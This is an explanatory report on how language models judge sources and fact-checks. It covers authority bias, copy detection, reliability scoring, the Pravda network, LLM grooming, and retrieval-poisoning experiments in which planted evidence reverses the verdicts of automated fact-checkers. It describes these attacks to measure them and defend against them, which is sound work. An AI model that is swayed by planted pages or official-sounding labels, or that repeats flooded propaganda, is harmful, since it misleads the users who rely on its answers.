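Newer models still have source preferences, although the tests have mostly used other kinds of material. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and also ran a swap test on pairs of items that met the same requirements. When choosing between products, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the one with a favoured shop's name 27 percentage points more often than the one with a disfavoured name, a preference rate of 63.5%. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

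These preferences can outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at cases where a model selected only one of two items, one of which met one fewer of the user's requirements. At the median, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. When the sources were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

The same researchers showed how training can create a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on choices in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. When the products were equally good, the models then chose that shop 70–75% of the time. A model fine-tuned on a dataset in which one fact-checker is nearly always right might likewise learn to favor that fact-checker, even when its evidence is poor.

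An appeal to authority can sway a model even if it doesn't name the source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions saying that, according to "the verified source", a wrong answer was correct. Seven of the eight models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, then abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no more errors than before.

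Institutional prestige also has some effect on research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting false conclusions among the agents' search results. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when a document was planted, and none did otherwise. The rate varied with the authority of the institution named as the source and with the document's style, but the document's rank in the search results made little difference.

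Low deference isn't always a good sign, though. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models answers that contradicted their own and attributed them to credible sources, such as an expert or a textbook. Half were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the source's answer 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 27%. Opus 5 would presumably accept fewer false fact-checks than Sonnet 5, but also fewer accurate ones.

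### A test for fact-checkers

None of these studies compares fact-checkers with different owners, but their results suggest that models can believe a fact-check more than its evidence justifies. Judging by the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, an official title probably makes a model more likely to believe a source. "Global Fact-Checking Network" sounds much like "International Fact-Checking Network", and a model that has learned little about either may treat them alike. A verdict label such as "Verified: false" also resembles the note that misled most of the models in Kumar and Chopra's experiment.

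A model could also make the opposite mistake and reject the GFCN's accurate checks along with its false ones because they are labeled "Russian". Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. When the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models, and fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty dropped from 85% to 0%, because the model associated Chinese people with the opposite view.

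To measure both mistakes, a tester could invent 100 local claims and write a fact-check of each, half with the verdict "True" and half with "False". Each fact-check would have three versions, one with evidence that supports the verdict, one with evidence that doesn't (like Lesk Facts' readings from the treatment plant), and one with no evidence. The tester would attribute each version in turn to an IFCN signatory, the GFCN, a ministry, an unknown site and nobody. (The test uses a signatory because the IFCN doesn't rule on claims itself.) The tester would then ask the model whether the claim is true, false or impossible to judge. This takes 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 prompts, and the main result is the share of answers that accept the verdict.

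The table shows invented results for three models. Each cell gives the acceptance rate with sound evidence, then with flawed evidence.

| Pattern | IFCN signatory | GFCN | Ministry | Unknown site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to status | 95% / 85% | 93% / 80% | 96% / 88% | 70% / 30% |
| Blanket distrust of the GFCN | 92% / 15% | 25% / 5% | 90% / 14% | 88% / 12% |
| Attention to evidence | 93% / 12% | 90% / 10% | 91% / 11% | 90% / 10% |

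A deferential model accepts most verdicts from official-sounding sources even when the evidence is flawed. A model with blanket distrust rejects the GFCN's verdicts even when the evidence is sound. If a model judges verdicts by their evidence, its acceptance rate falls by about 80 points when the evidence is flawed and changes little with the source's name. Low acceptance rates in every cell would suggest that the model resists new information in general.

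The version with no evidence needs a different standard, because a model that has only a verdict to go on can reasonably give more weight to a fact-checker with a good record. That record may vary by subject, so the tester could include some claims about the ministry's own conduct and some about matters in which it has no stake, such as whether a flood photograph is old. A model that used affiliation well would doubt the ministry's unsupported verdicts mainly when they concerned the ministry.

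To measure the label's effect separately, a tester could remove every sentence that reveals the verdict from the flawed articles and run the test again. If 40% of answers agreed with the fact-checker with the verdict and 15% without it, the label would account for 25 percentage points.

With 100 claims, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so detecting smaller gaps between sources would require more claims. Repeating the test with only the initials would show whether a model confuses the GFCN with the IFCN.

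## How to score reliability when sources copy one another

When a search returns several verdicts on the same claim, a system can combine them using a method from probability theory that weights each verdict by the fact-checker's record. This is better than counting the verdicts on each side, which favours whoever publishes most, or following the best-known fact-checker, which ignores everyone else. The method works well when the sources reach their verdicts independently, but very badly otherwise.

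### The basic model

The method uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds after the verdicts = odds before × (chance of these verdicts if the claim is true) / (chance of these verdicts if it is false)

If the fact-checkers work independently, the chance of getting all their verdicts is the product of the separate chances. The fraction then splits into one fraction for each fact-checker, its likelihood ratio:

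likelihood ratio = (chance of its verdict if the claim is true) / (chance of its verdict if the claim is false)

If a fact-checker correctly rates 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims, a "true" rating has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, so the odds that the claim is true rise ninefold. A "false" rating has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, so the odds fall to a ninth. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

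Two good fact-checkers will often agree because both are usually right, and the model allows for that. But it assumes that they don't tend to make the same mistakes on the same claims, and fact-checkers in the same network often do.

### Six verdicts against one

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start out even, at 1. One independent checker, right 90% of the time, says it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Six members of a single network, each right 70% of the time, say it is true, and each member's ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The final odds depend on how the six members reached their verdicts.

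| Treatment of the network | Network's ratio | Final odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent sources | (7/3)⁶ = 161.4 | 161.4/9 = 17.9 | 17.9/18.9 = 95% |
| One voice | 7/3 = 2.33 | 2.33/9 = 0.26 | 0.26/1.26 = 21% |
| Says "true" whatever the facts | 1/1 = 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0.11/1.11 = 10% |

The first row would still be wrong if the checker opposing the six were more accurate. Even if that independent checker were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would give the claim a 62% chance of being true.

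The last row is easy to overlook because a network that calls every claim true can have a good record. If 70% of the claims it chooses to check are true, it will be right 70% of the time, even though its verdicts carry no information. The developer can't detect this from a single accuracy figure, and needs separate figures for claims that turned out true and claims that turned out false.

### Partly dependent sources

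Most networks fall somewhere between six voices and one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of k sources have a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six sources are worth about 1.7.

True-or-false verdicts need a different calculation. In the model that Shao and colleagues use, several reports pass on the verdict of one shared source, and each report has some chance of getting it wrong. Applied to the six network members, still right 70% of the time each, the model gives these results:

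| Correlation between members' errors | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 21% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between members' errors removes more than half of the advantage of having several members. Six independent members would be unanimously wrong on 0.07% of claims, but with a correlation of 0.1 they would be unanimously wrong on about 1.7%, over 20 times as often.

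Shao and colleagues found that telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. They gave four models three reports from each of two sources and disclosed how closely the reports depended on their source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the reports erred independently, this meant they discarded real evidence, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were pure copies.

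It makes sense to count a network as a single source if its members take their positions from one owner. Counting IFCN signatories that way would discard useful evidence, because they mostly do their own checking even though they follow a common code.

### What models do with copies

By default, some models treat copies as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. The larger open model phi4 went from 21% to 90%.

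Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% after three identical reports but 100% after three differently worded ones, so rewording a story made it more persuasive. When a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims but also rejected all the true ones. None of these four models is current, and newer ones may do better.

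### Detecting copies from shared errors

Database researchers worked on this problem well before chatbots existed. In a field called truth discovery, they try to establish which of several conflicting values is right without knowing in advance which sources to trust. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) illustrate the problem with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two copied from a third, and majority voting gave the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

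Their main clue is shared mistakes. Accurate sources agree on right answers because there is only one right answer, but they have no reason to agree on a particular wrong one. If two independent sources have accuracies A₁ and A₂, and there are n possible wrong answers, then

chance of giving the same right answer = A₁ × A₂

chance of giving the same wrong answer = (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) estimates the chance that sources listing American state capitals are independent of each other. The chance is 0.004% for two sources that share four answers, three of them wrong, and 79% for two that share four correct answers.

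Shared errors are weaker evidence of copying in fact-checks because a true-or-false verdict has only one wrong answer. Suppose two fact-checkers are each right 80% of the time, and a copier copies 80% of its material. By the same formulas, each shared correct verdict multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and each shared wrong verdict by 4.2. A shared wrong detail with 50 possible wrong values, such as a date, multiplies the odds by about 200. Shared misspelt names, wrong dates and mistranslated quotations are therefore more useful for detecting copying than shared verdicts.

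Dong and colleagues tested their method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71% of the lists right. Weighting stores by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, discounting copies alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right 58% of the time, so being widely copied did not show that a store was accurate.

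Widely copied propaganda could mislead this method. The method estimates a source's accuracy from how often its answers match those currently treated as true, then uses the accuracy estimates to revise which answers are treated as true. If the first round ignored copying, a heavily duplicated source's answers could get the most votes, and the source could then be rated as accurate. Someone scoring fact-checkers can reduce this risk by including claims that outsiders have rechecked and fixing the answers to those claims before the calculation starts.

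### Timing, text and ownership

Timing can show who copied whom. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a method that uses the history of each source's updates to infer copying and how it changes over time. For fact-checks, the useful records are the first publication time and every later edit. If one site repeatedly publishes another's mistakes a few hours later, and removes them a few hours after the other does, it is probably copying. But several sites may all copy another source, such as a ministry's press office, without copying one another. The survey also covers sources that resemble one another for reasons other than copying, as fact-checkers might if a law forbids them all to reach a certain verdict.

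Shared text is the easiest sign of copying to detect automatically. Metales and colleagues compared five-word sequences in 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. That is a minimum, because their sample left out most of the archive and therefore many of the matching articles. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 were press releases. One was an article that an aggregator had republished, and 27 were false matches caused by things like login pages.

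The search caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. To catch those, the researchers compared names, dates and numbers, which survive rewording. Their test flags the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these items are new. It caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. However, it recognised just 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

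Removing copies before a model judges a claim helps. When Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 every report, the model accepted between 57% and 67% of the lies. When they kept only one report from each group of copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied lies, 14% of the reworded ones and 34% of those reworded with invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

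Counting the groups without judging the claim is much riskier. Even a detector that catches 92% of copies has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one copy out of ten, which would then look like a second source. Text matching also cannot detect coordination between outlets that agree on a false story beforehand and write it up separately.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many, proves that no rule can always separate copies from independent confirmation using only the reports and the sources' average accuracy. Two honest witnesses can produce exactly the same record as one witness and someone who repeats what that witness said. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about who owns or runs the sources, such as a company register, a shared editor or a founding agreement.

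Evidence of copying is often visible on the sources themselves. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) found groups of flight-information sites that displayed partners' logos, passed queries to one another or embedded another site's search form. Keeping only one site from each group raised the accuracy of majority voting from 86.4% to 92.7%.

Two outlets with the same owner can still be independent of each other on some claims. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate evidence for another. If Lesk Facts and a regional newspaper both cite the treatment plant's lead readings, they count as one source on that question. They may still count as two sources on how many old pipes the council has replaced, if the newspaper sent a reporter to look.

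*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to trace each source's support back to its "evidence root" and group the sources by root. A reasonable starting point is to put all members of an affiliated network in one group. A member would then get a separate vote on a claim if it showed its own interviews, documents or measurements.

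### Reliability by topic

A source's record on one subject can be a poor guide to its record on another. In the flight data that Li and colleagues collected, FlightAware often gave the wrong scheduled arrival time, even for a flight whose departure time it had right. Political interests make these differences in accuracy between subjects larger and more predictable.

Suppose outsiders recheck all 200 of Lesk Facts' articles and find that it was right on 147 of the 150 about scams and diets. The other 50 covered accusations against the council. Ten of those accusations were true, but the site admitted only two of them. It was right that the other 40 were false. Its overall accuracy was therefore 189 out of 200, or 94.5%. A developer who used that figure would trust the site on everything, including true accusations against the council, which it got right only 20% of the time.

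The likelihood ratio shows what this does to its verdicts. The site upholds 20% of true accusations against the council. Allow a 1% chance that it wrongly upholds a false one. The two possible verdicts then have very different weights:

- If it upholds an accusation, the ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20, which moves even odds to 95%.
- If it rejects an accusation, the ratio is 0.80/0.99 = 0.81, which moves even odds only to 45%.

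A Lesk Facts verdict in its sponsor's favor is almost worthless as evidence, while a verdict against the sponsor is strong evidence, even though both come from the same site on the same topic. The calculation quantifies the earlier point that verdicts against a sponsor deserve more confidence.

Narrow topics have few articles to count. Two admissions in ten cases are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. A common remedy is to add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict before calculating accuracy. A site with three correct verdicts out of three then scores 4/5, or 80%, instead of 100%. A site with no record scores 1/2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so its verdicts have no effect until somebody has checked a few. A developer with good data on similar sites could start from those sites' average accuracy instead.

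### Human ratings

Rechecking hundreds of verdicts takes a lot of work, so many developers will want to use existing ratings. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found correlations between the sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then filled in missing values statistically and combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 sites. Many later studies use these combined scores.

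The raters agree more on how the sites rank than on where to set a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the sites in one set would fail, compared with 29% in another, though part of the gap arises because the sets cover different sites. The raters can also disagree about individual outlets. Common Dreams, a left-leaning American site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers.

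Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging ratings removes one rater's quirks but not a bias that all the raters share. They also note that a single score per site doesn't reflect differences in quality within the site. The score can't go straight into the likelihood formula, because a site that scores 0.8 isn't necessarily right 80% of the time. To convert the score to a probability, a developer could recheck a sample of verdicts from sites with similar scores and use the share that were right.

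### Profiles and background checks by models

Language models can rate outlets that no human has rated. For *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 18 questions about each outlet, on topics such as its credibility and its stance on public figures. They then trained a simple classifier on the answers. The classifier matched Media Bias/Fact Check's three-level factuality label for 80.6% of outlets, compared with 57.1% for always guessing the most common label.

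The result is less useful than it looks, because the method did worse on obscure outlets and on those outside the United States, where ratings are scarcest. It missed 35% of the outlets with the lowest label. The model's training data may also have included Media Bias/Fact Check's pages, in which case the model was partly reproducing the site's ratings.

Another approach uses information about who shares a site's links instead of the model's existing knowledge. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that unreliable sites tend to appear in the same Telegram chats. The paper's best system, which also used the articles' text, sorted sites into three quality levels with 63% accuracy, compared with 36% for random guessing. It identified 101 of 171 unreliable sites. That might be enough to decide which sites a person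 should examine first, but it is not enough to block sites automatically.

A model can be given a written background check to reason about instead of a numerical score. The check describes an outlet's owners, funding, politics and past errors. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, July 2026) provides 21,921 web documents for writing such checks on 200 outlets. Researchers can use them to compare models on the same evidence without paying for live searches.

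The researchers compared the models' checks with those written by Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers. Even with the documents, the eight models reproduced only 25–30% of the facts tested and got 5–10% wrong. For GPT-4o mini, the documents raised the share of facts reproduced only slightly, from 28.3% to 29.9%, and also raised the error rate from 8.3% to 9.0%.

Local newspapers were the hardest to assess. The checks that the researchers graded by hand included 34 of local outlets, and 71% of those scored no more than 1 out of 3 for informativeness, usually because little had appeared online about the outlet. One check included the statement that the newspaper had no public record of failing a fact-check, which is also true of any newspaper that nobody has examined.

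For affiliated fact-checkers, a background check still has an advantage over a score. A model given the note "The town council funds this site" can discount the site's verdict on the waterworks but accept one on a phone scam, whereas a score of 0.7 gives it no basis for treating the two differently. At these error rates, models shouldn't write the checks unsupervised, but a person could write one for each of the few dozen fact-checkers that matter most.

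### Putting scores into search

The simplest way to use a score is to change the order of the search results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in July 2026, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight

They set the weights by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

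The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic, not that it was accurate. The share of misleading documents in the top five fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 documents to 14 across all ten questions, though it rose for two of them. The misleading documents carried honest labels, such as "AI-generated", and were harder to keep out when the researchers gave them more respectable ones.

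A weight of 0.90 for government sources may suit vaccine guidance, but it is too high for accusations against a government. Suppose the article on Lesk Facts, the council's site, has a similarity of 0.80 to a question about lead, and the *Lesk Courier*'s report has 0.85. After weighting, the article scores 0.72 and the report 0.64, so the council's denial ranks first. Giving Lesk Facts a weight of 0.30 on claims about the council would reduce the article's score to 0.24, while the site's articles on phone scams could keep the higher weight.

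Reranking also doesn't remove copies. If six sites reprint the council's article and all get the same weight, they can fill the top five results. The system should first group the copies and keep one from each group.

### Sites without ratings

Reliability ratings cover many sites but still miss a large share of news sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found scores for 71.5% of the news sites that AI search systems cited. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found scores for only 40.9% of the British and American news sources in Google's results, and it left Brazil out of its quality analysis because most Brazilian sources had no score.

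Treating unrated sites as bad sites can therefore favour governments. With the weights above, a Brazilian ministry would get 0.90, and an unrated local newspaper that contradicted it could get 0.35. This would happen most often in the countries and languages where raters have done the least work. It would be fairer to give unrated sites a neutral weight and look more closely at the evidence on the page. For an important language, the developer could pay local journalists to rate the 50 or so sites that come up most often.

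Neutral treatment does invite abuse, because a publisher with a bad score can move to a new address. Grouping by owner limits the benefit, since the new site joins the old group as soon as someone spots the connection. Publishers can also buy an old site with a good rating, or earn a good record on easy claims and use it on the few that matter to their sponsor. Separate scores by topic are a decent defence against that last trick. (Planting pages for search systems to find is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

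The raters' politics can also affect the scores. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), sites with more conservative American audiences tended to have lower quality scores, with a correlation of −0.35. Like the gap in NewsGuard's scores, this correlation alone doesn't show that the raters are biased.

The blind recheck suggested for NewsGuard's ratings would also help here if the panel compared left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same score. If the right-leaning sites are accurate more often, the ratings are too harsh on them, and the developer should correct the weights before using them. The same test would work for pro-government and opposition sites in any country.

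## How planted pages and missing coverage shape retrieved answers

Reliability scores help a system choose among the pages its search returns. They help much less if every page on a subject comes from one publisher, or if nobody reliable has written about it.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether Port Lesk's tap water is safe for baby formula. Most chatbots go through similar steps to answer, and Lesk Facts, the council-funded site, could affect the result at each one.

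The chatbot often decides whether to search. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) audited four chatbots, all of which made that choice themselves, according to its appendix. If the chatbot doesn't search, its answer comes from its weights, and Lesk Facts can influence it only through training.

If it does search, it rewrites the question as one or more queries. InFact, a research system for automated fact-checking, splits a claim into sub-questions and writes queries for each. For the parent, one query might be "Port Lesk water lead level" and another "Port Lesk lead fact check". The second would favour Lesk Facts, which uses those words in its headlines. The language of the query also matters. For Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, four AI assistants answered questions about Latvia's 2026 election. They cited sources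 that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. (The researchers work at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, which presumably affects which states they count as hostile.)

A search engine then ranks the pages it has indexed, partly by the links they receive from other sites. The council could therefore help Lesk Facts rank higher by linking to it from every department's website. Residents who link to the site to complain might also help it rank higher.

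InFact and a similar system, DEFAME, keep only the five pieces of evidence closest in meaning to the query. If a system stores passages instead of whole pages, one long council article could take several of the five places.

Next the model processes the text the system kept. That text may leave out the page footer, where Lesk Facts names its funder. Finally, the model writes an answer and usually adds links. An answer that begins "Fact-checkers found that the water meets legal limits" would give the parent the council's verdict without naming the council.

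The links are an unreliable record of what the model used. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates websites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the analysts had to infer its sources from the wording of its answers. A developer can instead log the queries, the results and the text passed to the model. If Lesk Facts appears in the log but not in the links, its article may still have shaped the answer.

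### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the usual example of publishing on a scale that might influence retrieved answers. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, dates the network's launch to 2014. Its first version was a news site about Crimea. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government's foreign-interference unit, exposed 193 of the network's sites and named the operation Portal Kombat. Andreyeva reports in *Taming the Machines* that TigerWeb, a Crimean company, runs the network, and that the company's head used to work for a firm that maintains the regional government's websites. This connects the network to the Russian authorities in Crimea but doesn't prove that Moscow directs it.

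The network grew quickly in 2024, adding sites for more countries in Europe, Africa and Asia, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). By November 2025, ISD had counted more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites. VIGINUM's higher count of sites may include addresses the network no longer uses. Very little of the material is original. Most comes from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and the rest from Russian state media and other outlets, often in machine translation.

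The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated in February 2025 that the sites published about three million articles a year with almost no genuine traffic or social media following. It concluded that their main purpose was to get propaganda into AI systems, because someone was paying to publish millions of pages that few people read, and crawlers were collecting those pages.

That is plausible, but it can't be the only explanation. The network is eight years older than ChatGPT, so it wasn't originally aimed at language models. Copying and translating by software is also cheap enough that an operator might do it without much of a plan. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* suggests that the network may also serve to get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT by carrying their stories at other addresses. Alyukov and colleagues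 point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a high article count could be useful even if the articles persuaded nobody.

John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, made the most direct statement of intent at a round table in Moscow in January 2025, when he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) quotes the remark but doesn't say that Dougan runs the Pravda network. The remark is good evidence that Russian propagandists have discussed influencing AI this way, but weaker evidence about the purpose of the network's sites.

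The Pravda network's few human readers matter because some of them link to it. ISD found that 919 outside sites linked to at least one Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025, and its analysts examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites.

| How the page used the link | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| Treated the article as credible | 81% |
| Mentioned its Russian origin, but not the operation behind it | 11% |
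| Identified it as part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Had the link somewhere incidental, such as a comment section | 5% |

*The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* were among the sites that treated the network as credible. But over three-quarters of the 303 were commentary sites, which include personal blogs, and a blog counts as much as *Politico* in these percentages. Some of the linked articles may also have been accurate, since the network copies ordinary news as well as propaganda.

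ISD warns that a link to one of the network's articles can raise the network in search results, even if the linking page refutes the article. That is likely, given how search engines use links, but the study didn't measure rankings. A fact-checker can reduce the risk by linking to an archived copy or by adding a "nofollow" tag, which signals to search engines that the link isn't an endorsement.

DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst also found 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. Nearly half were in Russian and only 133 in English. On X, they found 153 Community Notes, or corrections written by users, that linked to the network, mostly to debunk something. Counting links alone would make those corrections look like support.

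### LLM grooming and data voids

Two common explanations for why a chatbot repeats a claim from a site like this are LLM grooming and data voids. LLM grooming is flooding the web with text to change what language models output. A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) applied the term to searches for which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

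Alyukov and colleagues tried to determine whether grooming or data voids better explained links to the Pravda network in models' answers. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce such links in answers to all sorts of questions, whereas voids would produce them only for obscure ones. In their audit, almost all of the 34 answers with these links came in response to very specific questions, often about details that only Pravda sites had covered. They concluded that voids were the better explanation.

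But successful grooming could produce the same pattern. Flooding should work best where readers would find little else, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. A publisher can use a page for grooming when little else exists on the subject, so both explanations can apply to the same page.

A publisher can also create a void by inventing something. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that the attack had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Because Hansen didn't exist, no newspaper had written about him, so searches for his name returned mainly the false story. Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated it.

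Coverage can be missing for a single detail of a well-covered event. In November 2025 Ukrainian anti-corruption investigators searched the home of Timur Mindich, a friend of President Zelensky, and many newspapers reported it. A site in the Pravda network added that they had found jewels stolen from the Louvre. When Andreyeva asked four chatbots about the jewels in Russian, Perplexity confirmed the story and cited the network among its sources. ChatGPT answered that there were such reports but no definitive confirmation. Grok's answer was sceptical, and Gemini's described the claim as a probable information operation. A week later, Perplexity answered that reliable sources did not confirm the story.

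Dozens of reporters were following the Mindich investigation and were very unlikely to leave out the Louvre jewels, so a system could reasonably treat the lack of coverage as a sign that the story was false. The same reasoning would fail in Port Lesk. If only one reporter covers the town, the absence of other articles about lead in the water is weak evidence that the water is safe.

Some results fit neither explanation well. In the Latvian study, overt Russian state media and institutions accounted for most of the hostile citations, and the Pravda network for only 1%. The hostile citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where there should be no void, and they didn't increase before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute them mainly to how the assistants choose sources. Large Russian outlets publish heavily in Russian, so a search in that language may rank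 them highly even when good alternatives exist. The answers were generally factual, so many of these citations may have done little harm. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a much larger test with 6,000 questions, also found that models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news far more often.

A developer can tell these causes apart better than an outsider can. If a model repeats a false claim with search turned off, it probably learned the claim in training. If the claim appears only with search on, the developer can block the suspected sites and ask again. If adding one good page to the results corrects the answer, missing coverage was at least part of the problem.

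When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim rose from 10 to 13. The sample is too small to show whether the list affected agreement. One likely reason agreement didn't clearly fall is that other sites carried the same claims. Sadeghi describes this happening in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other sources.

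### Poisoned evidence in the laboratory

Retrieval poisoning means publishing or planting pages so that a system will fetch them and repeat their claims. Researchers have tested it on automated fact-checkers, which should be harder to fool than ordinary chatbots because they compare several pieces of evidence.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact2Fiction*, attacked three fact-checking systems, InFact, DEFAME and a simpler one. They used real claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, and kept only those that each system had got right. Each claim came with a fixed collection of web evidence, 823 items on average. The researchers added false items tailored to the way these systems break up a claim, then counted how often the verdict flipped between true and false.

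| System | Verdicts reversed with 1% added | Verdicts reversed with 8% added |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 46.0% | 59.9% |

One per cent is only about eight planted items per claim, but they had a large effect because the systems retrieved them so often. They made up 64.8% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. In InFact they made up only 25.4%, yet slightly more verdicts flipped, so an attacker doesn't need to supply most of the evidence a system uses.

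The defences helped only partly. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the reversal rate to 39.4% in both systems. Discarding evidence that looked suspiciously similar to other evidence lowered it to about 26%. A filter for unnatural writing would have helped little, because the planted text was about as natural as the rest.

These rates don't carry over directly to the open web. He and colleagues put the false items straight into the collection, but a real attacker would have to get pages indexed and then ranked above established sites. The systems chose evidence by similarity alone and ignored each site's reputation. Most of the experiments also used GPT-4o mini, which is long out of date.

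In one respect, though, the attacker's task was harder in the laboratory than it would be in a data void, because the eight false items had to compete with more than 800 others about the same claim. If only ten pages on the web mentioned lead in Port Lesk's water, eight new ones would make up almost half the total.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, tested what models do after a misleading document has reached them. He gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios on subjects such as politics, health and charity fraud. In each, the model acted as a research assistant and had to decide whether to include a document in a summary for the user. Claude Sonnet 4 included 61.7% of the misleading documents, the lowest rate, and three models included 98.3%.

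Then Schlichtkrull added a sentence that refuted the document, a critical note about its source, or both. Averaged over the 19 models, the share they passed on fell from about 88% to 39% with the refutation, 15% with the note and 5% with both. The published results cover only misleading documents, so they don't show how many accurate ones the models would have rejected after similar warnings.

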